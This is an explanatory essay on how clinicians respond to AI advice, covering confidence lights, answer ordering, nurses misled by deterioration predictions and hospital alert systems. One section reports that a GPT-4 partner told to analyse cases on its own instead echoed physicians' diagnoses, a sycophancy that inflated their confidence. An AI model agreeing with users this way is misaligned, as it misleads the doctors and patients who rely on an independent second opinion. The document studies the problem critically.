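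Three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and their ratings determined the color of the light. The trial's later registration lists the planned raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 would be rating advice from its own model family. The light would turn red if the raters' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

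Averaging protects against one badly calibrated model, but it can hide a low score from the one model that detects an error. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and two of the models give a wrong recommendation 95%. The light turns red only if the third gives it less than 50%. At 60%, the average is about 83% and the light is orange. Since green requires a perfect average, much correct advice will be orange too, so the colour will do little to help the doctor tell correct advice from wrong advice.

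The group with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be very small or almost as large as the loss in the first trial. The estimated gain is about half that loss, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second trial used a newer model and measured the benefit of a warning when both groups had flawed advice. The second trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy statement.

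Qazi and colleagues call the combination a behavioural nudge and suggest that it could preserve clinical judgment. The accuracy statement is closer to a nudge than the light is, because the light gives the physician new evidence about the case. She could score higher by discarding the recommendation whenever the light was red, without thinking harder about the patient. That may still be good for the patient, but the physician would be relying on a second machine to tell her when to use the first one's advice.

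When the light is wrong, it can do harm in two ways. A red light on correct advice may lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. An orange or green light on wrong advice can give the impression that other models have checked and approved it, so she may examine the case less thoroughly than she would have with no light. The 7.6-point gain is an average and doesn't show how often either happened.

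How much a red light means depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. In 1,000 cases it would perform as follows:

| | Advice wrong in half of cases, as in the trial | Advice wrong in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 500 | 260 |
| Share of red lights on wrong advice | 80% | 31% |
| Wrong recommendations without a red light | 100 | 20 |

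Under the trial's conditions, it would make sense for a physician to take every red light seriously. But in a clinic where the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, more than two-thirds of the red lights would be false alarms, and she might reasonably start to ignore them all, including the 80 that were justified.

Real errors are also likely to be harder for the light to detect than planted ones. The researchers wrote the planted errors into the recommendations, so a model rating the altered text could disagree with it simply because its own answer would have been different. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, the same model is likely to rate that mistake as plausible, and models trained on similar material may do the same. The light would then fail when the doctor most needed it. Clinicians in Kenyan primary care have used traffic-light advice with real patients, without planted errors.

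### Who gives the first opinion

An easier protection is to have the doctor commit to her own answer before she sees the advice, as Sánchez's calibrated clinician does. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with showing the advice first. It used the cases and 19-point scoring scheme from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial in which physicians with GPT-4 did barely better than those without it.

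Seventy US physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group of 27 pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first wrote answers using conventional resources, then pasted these in with the case and revised them after reading the AI's response. The system was also meant to produce a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with the AI's and criticised both.

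The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. After adjustment, the AI-first group scored 3 points higher, but this difference could be due to chance (confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which would determine a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

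That seems to conflict with the idea that the AI-first order does harm through anchoring. But the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' 75%, and nobody had planted errors in its output, so a physician who anchored on it was usually anchoring on something good. Researchers at Columbia University found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this was true even of physicians. If Everett's physicians had received Qazi's flawed recommendations, the AI-first order could well have produced worse results than the other order.

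Answering first also leaves a record of what the physician thought, so a hospital can see what the advice changed. In Everett's trial, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. The same count was impossible in the AI-first group. Some of the changes may have come from looking at the case a second time, since no group revised its answers without AI. Still, 14 of the 43 physicians gave the AI only the required case and answers, and all 14 changed something after reading its response.

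### The AI's list moves towards the doctor's

While reading the transcripts, the researchers noticed an unexpected flaw in the doctor-first order. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but its list often looked like the physician's.

To check this, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's output with physicians' initial answers to the same vignette. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had received her answers, but in only 3% (one case out of 29) when it had received only the vignette. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers and in 24% when it had not.

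A language model generates its answer from all the text in the conversation, so telling it to ignore the physician's diagnoses doesn't remove them, and they can still influence every word that follows. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with their users, which earlier research links to training that rewards answers people like.

The check was small, came after the trial ended, and covered only two of the six vignettes. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether two diagnoses matched. The AI's list also had room for five diagnoses, so it could include the physician's three and add two of its own. Even so, the difference between one case in 29 and nearly half of them is unlikely to be due to chance.

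A second opinion is valuable mainly because the second doctor might have disagreed. If a resident suspects pneumonia and a colleague independently reaches the same diagnosis, she should be more confident. His agreement should count for much less if he has read her note and tends to repeat what is in it. In Everett's trial, nearly all the physicians, including 97% of the doctor-first group, said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas.

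Patients' input can cause the same problem. In a simulation with six recent models, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that diagnostic accuracy fell substantially when simulated patients described their problems in a biased way, and that better prompts offered limited protection. Combining a conversational model with a separate reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy. A hospital could try something similar with doctors by sending the AI only the case, saving its analysis, and then adding the doctor's answers in a separate step. The doctor and the AI would each finish their own analysis before seeing the other's.

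### Changed decisions for two versions of one patient

Everett's physicians had to list diagnoses and evidence. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about what to do with a patient, and whether GPT-4's advice changed those decisions equally for different patients. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a morning walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both speaking from the same script. The physicians didn't know there were two versions.

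The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's care and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, they read a response that the researchers had prepared with the model. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 anything.

The correct answer to the first question was to send the patient to the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin. Only 12% of the physicians chose this unaided, while 62% preferred daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Across all four questions, average accuracy later rose from 47% to 65% for the white male patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black female patient. Much of that improvement came from the first question.

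Thinking again probably would not have led so many physicians to the right answer, although no group made a second attempt without AI to test this. A stronger objection is that GPT-4 had an easier task. The physicians had to read the patient's heart tracing themselves, and some apparently missed a subtle abnormality that was stated outright in the text given to GPT-4. Goh and colleagues reply that the patient's overall cardiac risk would have been moderate with or without that finding. This only partly answers the objection, because a physician who missed the abnormality might still have been swayed by seeing it in writing.

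To test for demographic bias, the researchers compared the improvement for the two patients. It was about 18 points for both, and the gap between them went from 16 points to 15. That is reassuring, although with 25 physicians in each group the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The gap was surprising because an earlier experiment with the same videos had found a different pattern of bias. Goh and colleagues could not explain it but suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

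The test was also narrower than the phrase "without exacerbating bias" suggests. For the first two questions, the physicians read a consistent prepared response, so bias could enter only if they gave the same advice more weight for one patient than for the other. The researchers did check that GPT-4's suggestions stayed similar when they varied the patient's stated race or sex. A model with a built-in shortcut, like the ones Jabbour's team trained, would be a much harder test. Advice that helps both groups equally also leaves any existing gap between them unchanged.

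Nine months after their last checks, Goh and colleagues gave the same case to newer versions of ChatGPT. Some of the answers recommended the stress test within two or three days, the same mistake most of the physicians had made on their own. Such an answer would have confirmed a physician's mistake, so with these versions the trial's improvement on the first question might have largely disappeared, even if doctors responded to advice in the same way.

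Doctors risk nothing by changing an answer in an experiment, and they may be slower to adopt a chatbot's suggestions when treating real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of this in a randomized trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Comparing whole groups of notes could easily miss a doctor who copied one wrong diagnosis among many right ones, so the trial's report goes too far in calling this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

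## Nurses judging patients beside a risk prediction

A deterioration score is much shorter than a chatbot's analysis, and it is usually on a nurse's screen whether or not she asked for it. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how such a score changes nurses' judgment of their patients. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses.

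### Ten patients and four displays

Each participant judged ten real patients from past intensive care records, as if monitoring them remotely. Every display charted the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. What the AI added to the chart varied:

- nothing
- a percentage, the predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
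- both the percentage and the annotations

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The cases were historical, so the researchers could compare the ratings with what had happened. Higher concern for patients who had an emergency and lower concern for those who didn't counted as better performance.

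This experiment included a display without AI, so it can show whether the AI made participants' judgments worse or merely failed to help. The mammogram study and the Pakistani chatbot trial couldn't separate the two. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' account for general readers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

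### How performance can fall by more than 100%

The share of correct answers can't fall by more than 100%, so these figures must measure something else. A caption in the AI Frontiers article describes them as the change in concern relative to how well participants told emergency patients from the others without AI. The simplest formula that fits this description is:

change in performance = change in concern in the right direction / baseline gap

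The baseline gap is nurses' average concern for emergency patients minus their average concern for other patients, both without AI. Concern moves in the right direction when it rises for an emergency patient or falls for a stable one.

The patients and ratings in this example are invented. Participants without AI rate emergency patients 6 on average and stable patients 3, so the baseline gap is 3 points. Mr Brandt's heart rate has been rising for hours and he is about to collapse. Mrs Cole has a few odd readings but will be fine.

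| Patient and prediction | Concern without AI | Concern with the prediction | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Brandt, correct prediction of 90% | 6 | 7.8 | +60% |
| Mr Brandt, misleading prediction of 5% | 6 | 2.7 | −110% |
| Mrs Cole, correct prediction of 5% | 3 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Mrs Cole, misleading prediction of 85% | 3 | 6.3 | −110% |

A loss of 50% for each patient would give both a rating of 4.5. A loss of 100% would bring Mr Brandt down to 3, the usual rating for a stable patient. At 110%, the nurse worries slightly less about Mr Brandt, who is about to collapse, than about a typical stable patient, and she worries more about Mrs Cole than about a typical emergency. If she had both of them on her screen with misleading predictions, she would go to Mrs Cole first.

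Like the weight of advice, these percentages don't show whether care would change. If the nurse goes to the bedside only when her concern rating reaches 5, the misleading prediction stops her from going to Mr Brandt, but she would still see him if her threshold were 2. AI Frontiers says that nurses "consistently misclassified" emergencies as non-emergencies when routine cases came with misleading predictions, but concern ratings can't be counted as misclassifications until someone chooses a cut-off.

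The losses were about twice as large as the gains, but the invented ratings show that this can happen even when people find right and wrong predictions equally convincing. All four rows assume the same weight of advice, 0.6, and treat a prediction of 90% as advice to give a rating of 9. Mr Brandt's correct prediction is 3 points from the nurse's own rating and his misleading one is 5.5 points away, so the same trust moves her rating much further in the wrong direction. Something similar probably happened in the experiment, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses judged easily on their own. On those cases, a bad prediction could worsen their ratings much more than a good one could improve them.

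The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, much as people in the Swedish eardrum experiment gave way to good and bad advice about equally often. The researchers also say that the losses did not come from lack of effort or from consciously leaving the decision to the AI, and that the AI seemed to change how nurses thought about patients. That last claim is harder to establish from concern ratings, which would look much the same if nurses had deliberately compromised between their own judgement and the AI's prediction.

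### The red bar beside the annotations

Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results. The annotations should have been most useful when the prediction was wrong. If the display shows a 5% risk for Mr Brandt but also highlights a heart rate that has climbed all night, the nurse has a reason to doubt the prediction. But Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the inaccurate prediction.

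*Early Investments for Teaming Dividends* (Morey, Gifford and Rayo, 2024) describes the development of two algorithms that predict a patient's collapse five minutes ahead. The researchers made the algorithms easier to interpret and thought this had benefited the people and software as a team, so they had reason to expect more from explanations in the 2025 experiment. There, explanations did not consistently make up for poor predictions (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). The heatmaps given to doctors in Jabbour's study were similarly disappointing.

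When participants saw the annotations without a prediction, the annotations improved some judgments and worsened others, as the predictions did, but by less. The choice of which measurements to highlight can mislead even if each one is accurate. Highlighting Mr Brandt's normal oxygen level, for example, would draw attention away from his heart rate.

The prediction appeared as a solid red bar. Rayo said that whatever effect the annotations had was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator". The bar's prominence is a plausible explanation, since a nurse can take it in at a glance and anchor on it before reading any of the chart. Mrs Adler's resident might do the same with the red "60%".

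But the bar also differed from the annotations in the information it gave. The nurse had to give a number from 0 to 10, and she could turn a prediction of 80% into an 8 without thinking about the patient, whereas she still had to interpret a highlighted potassium level. None of the four displays showed the prediction in small grey type, so the experiment can't show how much of the prediction's influence came from the red bar and how much from a percentage that was easy to convert into an answer.

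A hospital could test whether the bar influences nurses more than the number alone by showing half of its nurses the bar and the other half the same percentage in plain text. If both groups shifted their judgments equally far towards the prediction, redesigning the bar would achieve little, and the hospital would do better to show the prediction only after nurses had made their own judgment.

Showing the prediction less prominently, as a plain grey number, would probably lead nurses to make smaller mistakes with bad predictions but also get less help from good ones. The annotations alone influenced nurses less than the predictions did, and they reduced both the harm and the benefit. Nurses would get better at telling good predictions from bad ones only if they also looked at the chart.

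The first item on the researchers' preliminary list of design principles is that a machine should show people how it is misaligned with the world, even when it has not detected the problem. This is demanding, because software can't report such an error directly. But it can show that its latest blood test is ten hours old, or place the measurements where a nurse will notice that they don't fit the prediction. The display with both predictions and annotations came close to the second idea, but the red bar still influenced nurses more than the annotations did.

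### Students at a screen

Students made up 97% of the participants, and most were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether years on a ward protect nurses from being misled by a bad prediction. AI Frontiers says studies have found that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from AI mistakes. The radiology experiments, however, often found that experience helped, sometimes a great deal, so senior nurses may not do as badly as these students.

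Rayo says the large number of participants, recruited through a course activity, gives the team high confidence in its findings. The lab's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 people. But the study used only ten patients, and the largest gains and losses come from the extremes of that small set. More students would make the estimates for these ten patients more precise without showing whether another ten would give similar results. The students' judgments in a course activity also don't affect any patient's care, and some students may have assumed that the software was there to show them the right answer.

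Participants in the remote-monitoring task had a chart and sometimes an AI output, but no colleague to ask. A nurse on a ward can also look at Mr Brandt's skin, ask him how he feels, repeat a measurement or call over a colleague who looked after him yesterday. Mrs Adler's nurse knew about the walk to the bathroom, which a chart of vital signs would not have shown. Such information should make a bad prediction easier to reject. But a falsely low prediction may keep a nurse from going to the bedside, where she would have found the evidence against it. The results apply more directly to nurses who watch patients from a remote station.

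The cases were deliberately chosen to include bad predictions, so this experiment, like the mammogram one, can't show how often the algorithm would fail in a hospital. If every prediction were either among the most correct or among the most misleading, the reported gains would outweigh the losses as long as the share of misleading predictions stayed below a threshold between 31% and 41%. A decent algorithm should mislead far less often than that, so the average nurse would probably judge patients better with it than without it.

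### Testing the nurse and the algorithm together

Morey and colleagues don't think an average is good enough, and propose two minimum requirements for AI in settings where mistakes can kill. Evaluators should measure how well people and AI perform together, and they should use challenging cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The researchers call their version of this Joint Activity Testing and have been developing it since 2020.

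For a deterioration score, evaluators would choose past patients with known outcomes and sort them by how misleading the algorithm's predictions were. Nurses would then judge these patients with and without the score. The evaluators would report results separately for good, mediocre and bad predictions to show how quickly the nurses' judgment worsens as the predictions get worse.

The separate results for correct and misleading predictions matter because emergencies are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients will have an emergency, and the algorithm gives 8 of them a falsely low risk but is right about everyone else. It is right about 99.2% of patients but wrong about 40% of the emergencies. If each correct prediction improved a nurse's performance by 60% and each misleading one worsened it by 110%, she would do much better on average across all 1,000 patients, but about 8% worse across the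 20 emergencies than she would without the algorithm.

A careful test of the algorithm alone would reveal those 8 patients too, but not whether nurses catch them. People tend to guess that from how nurses and the algorithm perform separately. If the algorithm misses 10% of emergencies, a nurse working alone misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 2%. But if a reassuring prediction leads the nurse to overlook 80% of the patients that the algorithm missed, both will miss 8%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging AI safety by the joint reliability of people and AI, and by how their errors interact. In the Ohio State experiment, the nurses and the algorithm had different weaknesses when tested separately, but showing the nurses the prediction made their errors more like the algorithm's.

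The more accurate product can therefore be the worse purchase. Suppose product A is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000 and nurses catch 10 of those errors, while product B is wrong about 80 but displays its evidence so well that nurses catch 48. If nurses use both products' correct predictions equally well, A leaves 40 errors uncaught and B leaves 32. A test of the algorithms alone would favour A. Moehring, quoted in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, doubts that the best-performing model will always be the best for people.

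Testing an algorithm alone still has large advantages. It costs little and can cover tens of thousands of past patients, enough to find failures in small groups that no set of ten cases would include. It can also estimate how often the algorithm is wrong at a particular hospital, which a joint test with deliberately chosen bad predictions can't do. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, combines the two kinds of test. Evaluators document the algorithm's performance in the local population and then measure how clinicians interact with it, including automation bias.

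AI Frontiers calls joint testing "currently the only reliable method" for predicting the real-world impact of people working with AI. That claim is too strong, because the method's largest medical example tested students at a screen. A randomized trial on working wards would be more direct evidence, although it might need very many patients to include enough rare failures. Evaluations after installation often discover failures only in retrospect, because confirmed diagnoses typically arrive days or weeks after the prediction (*Validation is not enough*).

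The researchers admit that joint tests are slow and expensive and require expertise, and they are writing software and a guide to simplify them. They may also have a stake in wider use of the method. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, lists Morey and Rayo alongside a licensing manager. The page also advertises predictions beyond the conditions tested, but ten patients are too few to support that claim. The basic proposal doesn't depend on it, and a hospital could try a small version without buying anything, by asking 20 of its own nurses to judge a few dozen past patients with and without the score.

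Such a test would also make legal duties of human oversight somewhat more concrete. AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 of the EU AI Act for requiring oversight without examining how AI shapes the overseer's decisions. A vendor can show that its screen has a button for rejecting a prediction, but only a test with misleading predictions would show whether nurses use it when they should.

The researchers also warn against relying on patches. If a test finds that the algorithm misses patients like Mr Brandt, the vendor can retrain it on similar cases, but the retrained version may fail on patients it used to get right, and no test covers every kind of patient. The researchers would rather help nurses recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. Their experiment shows how difficult this is. Highlighting the relevant data was an obvious way to help, but it made no significant difference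 when shown beside the red bar.

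## Alerts that send staff to the bedside

In the Ohio State experiment, a misleading prediction could change only a rating on a screen, but on a working ward a similar score can send a critical care team to a patient nobody had called about. The visit may save the patient's life. It also takes the team away from other work, and staff often can't tell that an alert was false until someone has gone to the bedside.

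### A red score at eleven hospitals

Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study of such an alert in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The study covers 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey. The alert relies on the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that the software company Epic offers with its electronic patient records. Hundreds of hospitals use the index.

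*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates each patient's EDI score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Scores below 30 are green, those from 30 are yellow and those from 60 are red. When a patient's score turns red, the system messages the phones of the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards when their condition worsens. It sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care only, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

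The hospitals chose not to alert the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor. They wanted to limit administrative work and prevent delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which interviewed the group's chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, in 2024. The message to the team includes the main reason for the alert. Before a pilot began in May 2023, a committee checked how often the alerts fired and for which patients, and made them less sensitive.

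Without the automatic message, somebody on the ward has to decide to call the team. A junior nurse may hesitate to do that at three in the morning, especially if the last team she called found nothing wrong. With the message, the team hears about a red patient even if nobody on the ward calls, but the team still has to decide what to do for the patient.

### Fewer deaths after the rollout

The researchers compared patients with red scores before and after the hospitals introduced the system, 23,132 in all. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results:

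| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response activation during their stay | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. More than 60% of these patients had no team activation even after the rollout, although all had reached the red band. The suppression rules probably account for some of these cases, and in others the team may have looked at the record and decided against a visit.

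The death rate fell by 4.5 percentage points, but the patients in the two periods were not equally ill. After adjusting for differences in risk, the researchers found that the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) fell by 18%, compared with 24% before adjustment. Part of the raw improvement therefore seems to come from patients in the later period being healthier to begin with. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower the starting death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

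That would still be a large effect for a text message, perhaps implausibly large. For every 100 patients, about 12 more had a team activation after the rollout. If those activations alone produced the improvement, about one in four of them prevented a death, and critical care teams are probably not that effective. Some of the benefit could have come from the team reaching patients earlier whom it would have visited anyway, or from ward staff learning to take high scores seriously, and the rest may have had causes unrelated to the alert.

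A before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, and several changes at these hospitals could also have saved lives. In 2024 the group was still finishing the installation of Epic's record system. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from an organisation of nurse leaders, reports that the group had also introduced a sepsis alert and begun reviewing patient deaths to learn from them.

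The alert may also have changed who counted as high-risk. Suppose that 231 of 1,000 red patients died before the rollout. Nurses newly trained on the score then measure vital signs more often and record brief bad readings they would previously have missed. Another 242 patients turn red for an hour and recover. If 231 patients still die, the death rate among red patients drops to 18.6%, the figure in the study, even though no lives were saved. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this, but only as far as the record shows that the added patients were healthier.

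Mortality among all inpatients would not have this problem, since it counts every patient whether or not they turn red. In 2024, RWJBarnabas Health told Becker's Hospital Review that its inpatient mortality had fallen by 15%, though nobody outside the group had yet reviewed that figure. If the figure is right, the improvement can't be due only to more of the less sick patients turning red, but the sepsis alert and the death reviews could still account for all of it.

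Hospital deaths are also an imperfect measure because they can fall without anyone living longer. A response team's visit can start a conversation about how much treatment a patient wants, and some patients may then leave to die at home or in a hospice. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) studied two British ward areas that began alerting a response team automatically. Orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 among 2,139 patients to 135 among 2,263, while deaths fell from 173 to 147. It is encouraging that deaths fell even as these orders increased, but this was another before-and-after study.

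Nahass and his co-authors attribute the lower mortality to staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages working together, not to the score alone. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". He and several other authors work for the hospital group, so they were evaluating their own programme. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the effect, which goes too far. Xi (2026) more accurately describes an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

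### Patients just above and just below 65

A fairer comparison would involve patients in the same hospital at the same time, some with an alert and some without. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison at Stanford Hospital, without randomization, in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Stanford used the same Epic index but set the threshold at 65, so a score that peaked at 62 would have triggered a message to the response team in New Jersey but no alert at Stanford.

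The Stanford alert went to the patient's nurse and physician and prompted them to meet for a short structured discussion. They used a checklist to look for reasons the patient might be getting worse and considered preventive steps, though the hospital didn't require any particular action.

Whether a patient's score peaks at 64.8 or 65.2 is largely luck, since one slightly fast pulse can make the difference. Patients just below the alert threshold of 65 should therefore resemble those just above it in everything except the alert. Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. They drew one line through the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another through those of patients above it, then measured the gap between the lines at 65. Of 9,938 patients admitted to four medical units in 2021 and 2022, the main analysis included the about 950 whose highest score was within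 seven points of the threshold.

At the threshold score of 65, the alert lowered the risk of an escalation in care (a rapid response activation, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1, so the benefit could be very small or very large, and the interval included zero when the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold. However, they ran a good check on the method, using patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to anyone. Outcomes for these patients did not jump significantly at 65.

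The Stanford study counted a visit from the rapid response team as a bad outcome that the alert was supposed to prevent, while the New Jersey alert was meant to increase such visits. This makes the Stanford result harder to interpret. If the alert has already brought a doctor to the bed, the nurse has less reason to call the team, so the number of escalations falls even if the patient is no better. Transfers to intensive care, which are less open to this objection, fell by an estimated 7.5 points, but that could be due to chance.

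The Stanford study estimated that the death rate was 0.4 points lower with the alert, but the true effect could be anywhere from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. The fall reported in New Jersey is well within that range, so the Stanford study neither confirms nor contradicts it. The method also measures the effect only for patients with scores close to 65. A nurse is probably already worried about a patient who reaches 90, so an alert might add nothing.

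Gallo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only one trial randomizing individual patients to an early warning score, which found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. The best randomized evidence for alerts comes from a different kind of score, computed by an algorithm from nurses' documentation. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial that randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Changes such as a new sepsis programme should have affected both groups, so they are a much weaker explanation for the difference. The trial doesn't show that Epic's index would do as well, and the tested score's success came from information that nurses had entered in the record.

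Hospitals that don't want to randomize can generate alerts for all patients but send them to staff for only one of two groups. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study that did this with 2,740 patients on four units. A hospital group that introduces an alert in stages could also generate alerts, without sending them, at the hospitals still waiting for it, at almost no cost.

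### What a lower threshold costs

RWJBarnabas Health and Stanford chose different thresholds for the same index. Stanford chose 65 after testing the index on 6,232 of its own patients. At that threshold, 20% of alerts were right (precision), and 20% of the patients who deteriorated got an alert (recall). A nurse who read a score of 65 as a 65% chance of deterioration would therefore overestimate the average risk among flagged patients about threefold.

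The table uses an example of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, and each alert takes 20 minutes of a nurse's time. The first row uses Stanford's figures for a 20% threshold, and the other two rows are guesses about what lower thresholds might do.

| Threshold | Alerts | Deteriorating patients found | Deteriorating patients missed | False alarms | Nursing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
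| 65 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 17 hours |
| 60 | 110 | 18 | 32 | 92 | 37 hours |
| 50 | 300 | 33 | 17 | 267 | 100 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 65 to 60 finds eight more patients for 20 more hours of work, or two and a half hours each. Lowering it again to 50 finds another 15, but each takes more than four hours. Four hours of nursing is worthwhile if it saves a life, but a poor use of time if the patient would have recovered anyway, or if another patient wasn't turned or got antibiotics late in the meantime.

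The table also overstates the benefit of the alerts, because nurses will already be worried about some of the patients the alerts find. If nurses had already noticed eight of the ten patients flagged at 65, the hospital would spend 17 hours finding the other two.

UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor called BioButton for about a year. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the nurse Melissa Beebe said that she and her colleagues noticed the sickest patients much faster than the device did. Beebe is a union representative, but her employer reached much the same conclusion. It stopped using BioButton and said the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

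Hospitals can also reduce the work by silencing repeat alerts. At Duke University's hospitals, a newer deterioration alert pages staff when a patient's risk passes a threshold, then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. This spares staff a page every 20 minutes about a patient they have just seen. But if they check her at noon and find nothing, the system won't page them again if she gets worse at two.

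RWJBarnabas Health is now studying patients whose scores rise rapidly, hoping to intervene before the scores turn red. This may catch people like Mr Brandt, whose heart rate had been climbing for hours. It would also effectively lower the threshold for some patients, so response teams would have more beds to visit unless the hospitals raised it for others.

### Who answers the alert

In New Jersey, the additional work went first to the response teams. For every 1,000 high-risk stays, 122 more involved a team activation than before. AONL describes the team as a nurse with either a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. If each activation occupies two people for half an hour, the increase adds 122 hours of staff time per 1,000 high-risk stays. It matters a great deal whether the hospital hires people for these hours or takes them from a critical care unit.

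The bedside nurse doesn't receive the message, but she still has to tell the team about the patient when they arrive. Mrs Adler's night nurse, for example, would have to explain the walk to the bathroom. The bedside nurse is often the person best able to recognise a false alarm, so sending her the message first might prevent some visits, but it would also bring back the delay that the hospitals wanted to avoid.

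Elven Mitchell is an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California and serves on its rapid response team. He told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. This takes nurses away from patients the hospital already knows are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the final decision, and that it tests and monitors the tools rigorously.

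Even if Mitchell's estimate is right and half the alerts are false, the alerts may be quite good. Their precision would be 50%, well above the 20% in Stanford's test, although the two may not count false alarms in the same way. A data scientist could be proud of that result, even though nurses would find half the alerts wrong. The compulsory check makes this worse, because a nurse who can see from across the room that the patient is fine still has to stop what she is doing.

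Alerts can also reduce work. In the hospital described in *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records*, nurses on the emergency team used to search patient records for people at risk, and could miss them if nobody on the ward called. Automatic alerts partly replaced that search. Alerts may therefore save time in hospitals where nurses already search records, but they add a task in hospitals where nobody does. The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether staff have gained or lost time.

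### What nurses say about the alerts

Nurses complain about more than deterioration scores. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by the market research firm Black Book Research. In the survey, 63% said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Sixty-five percent felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI.

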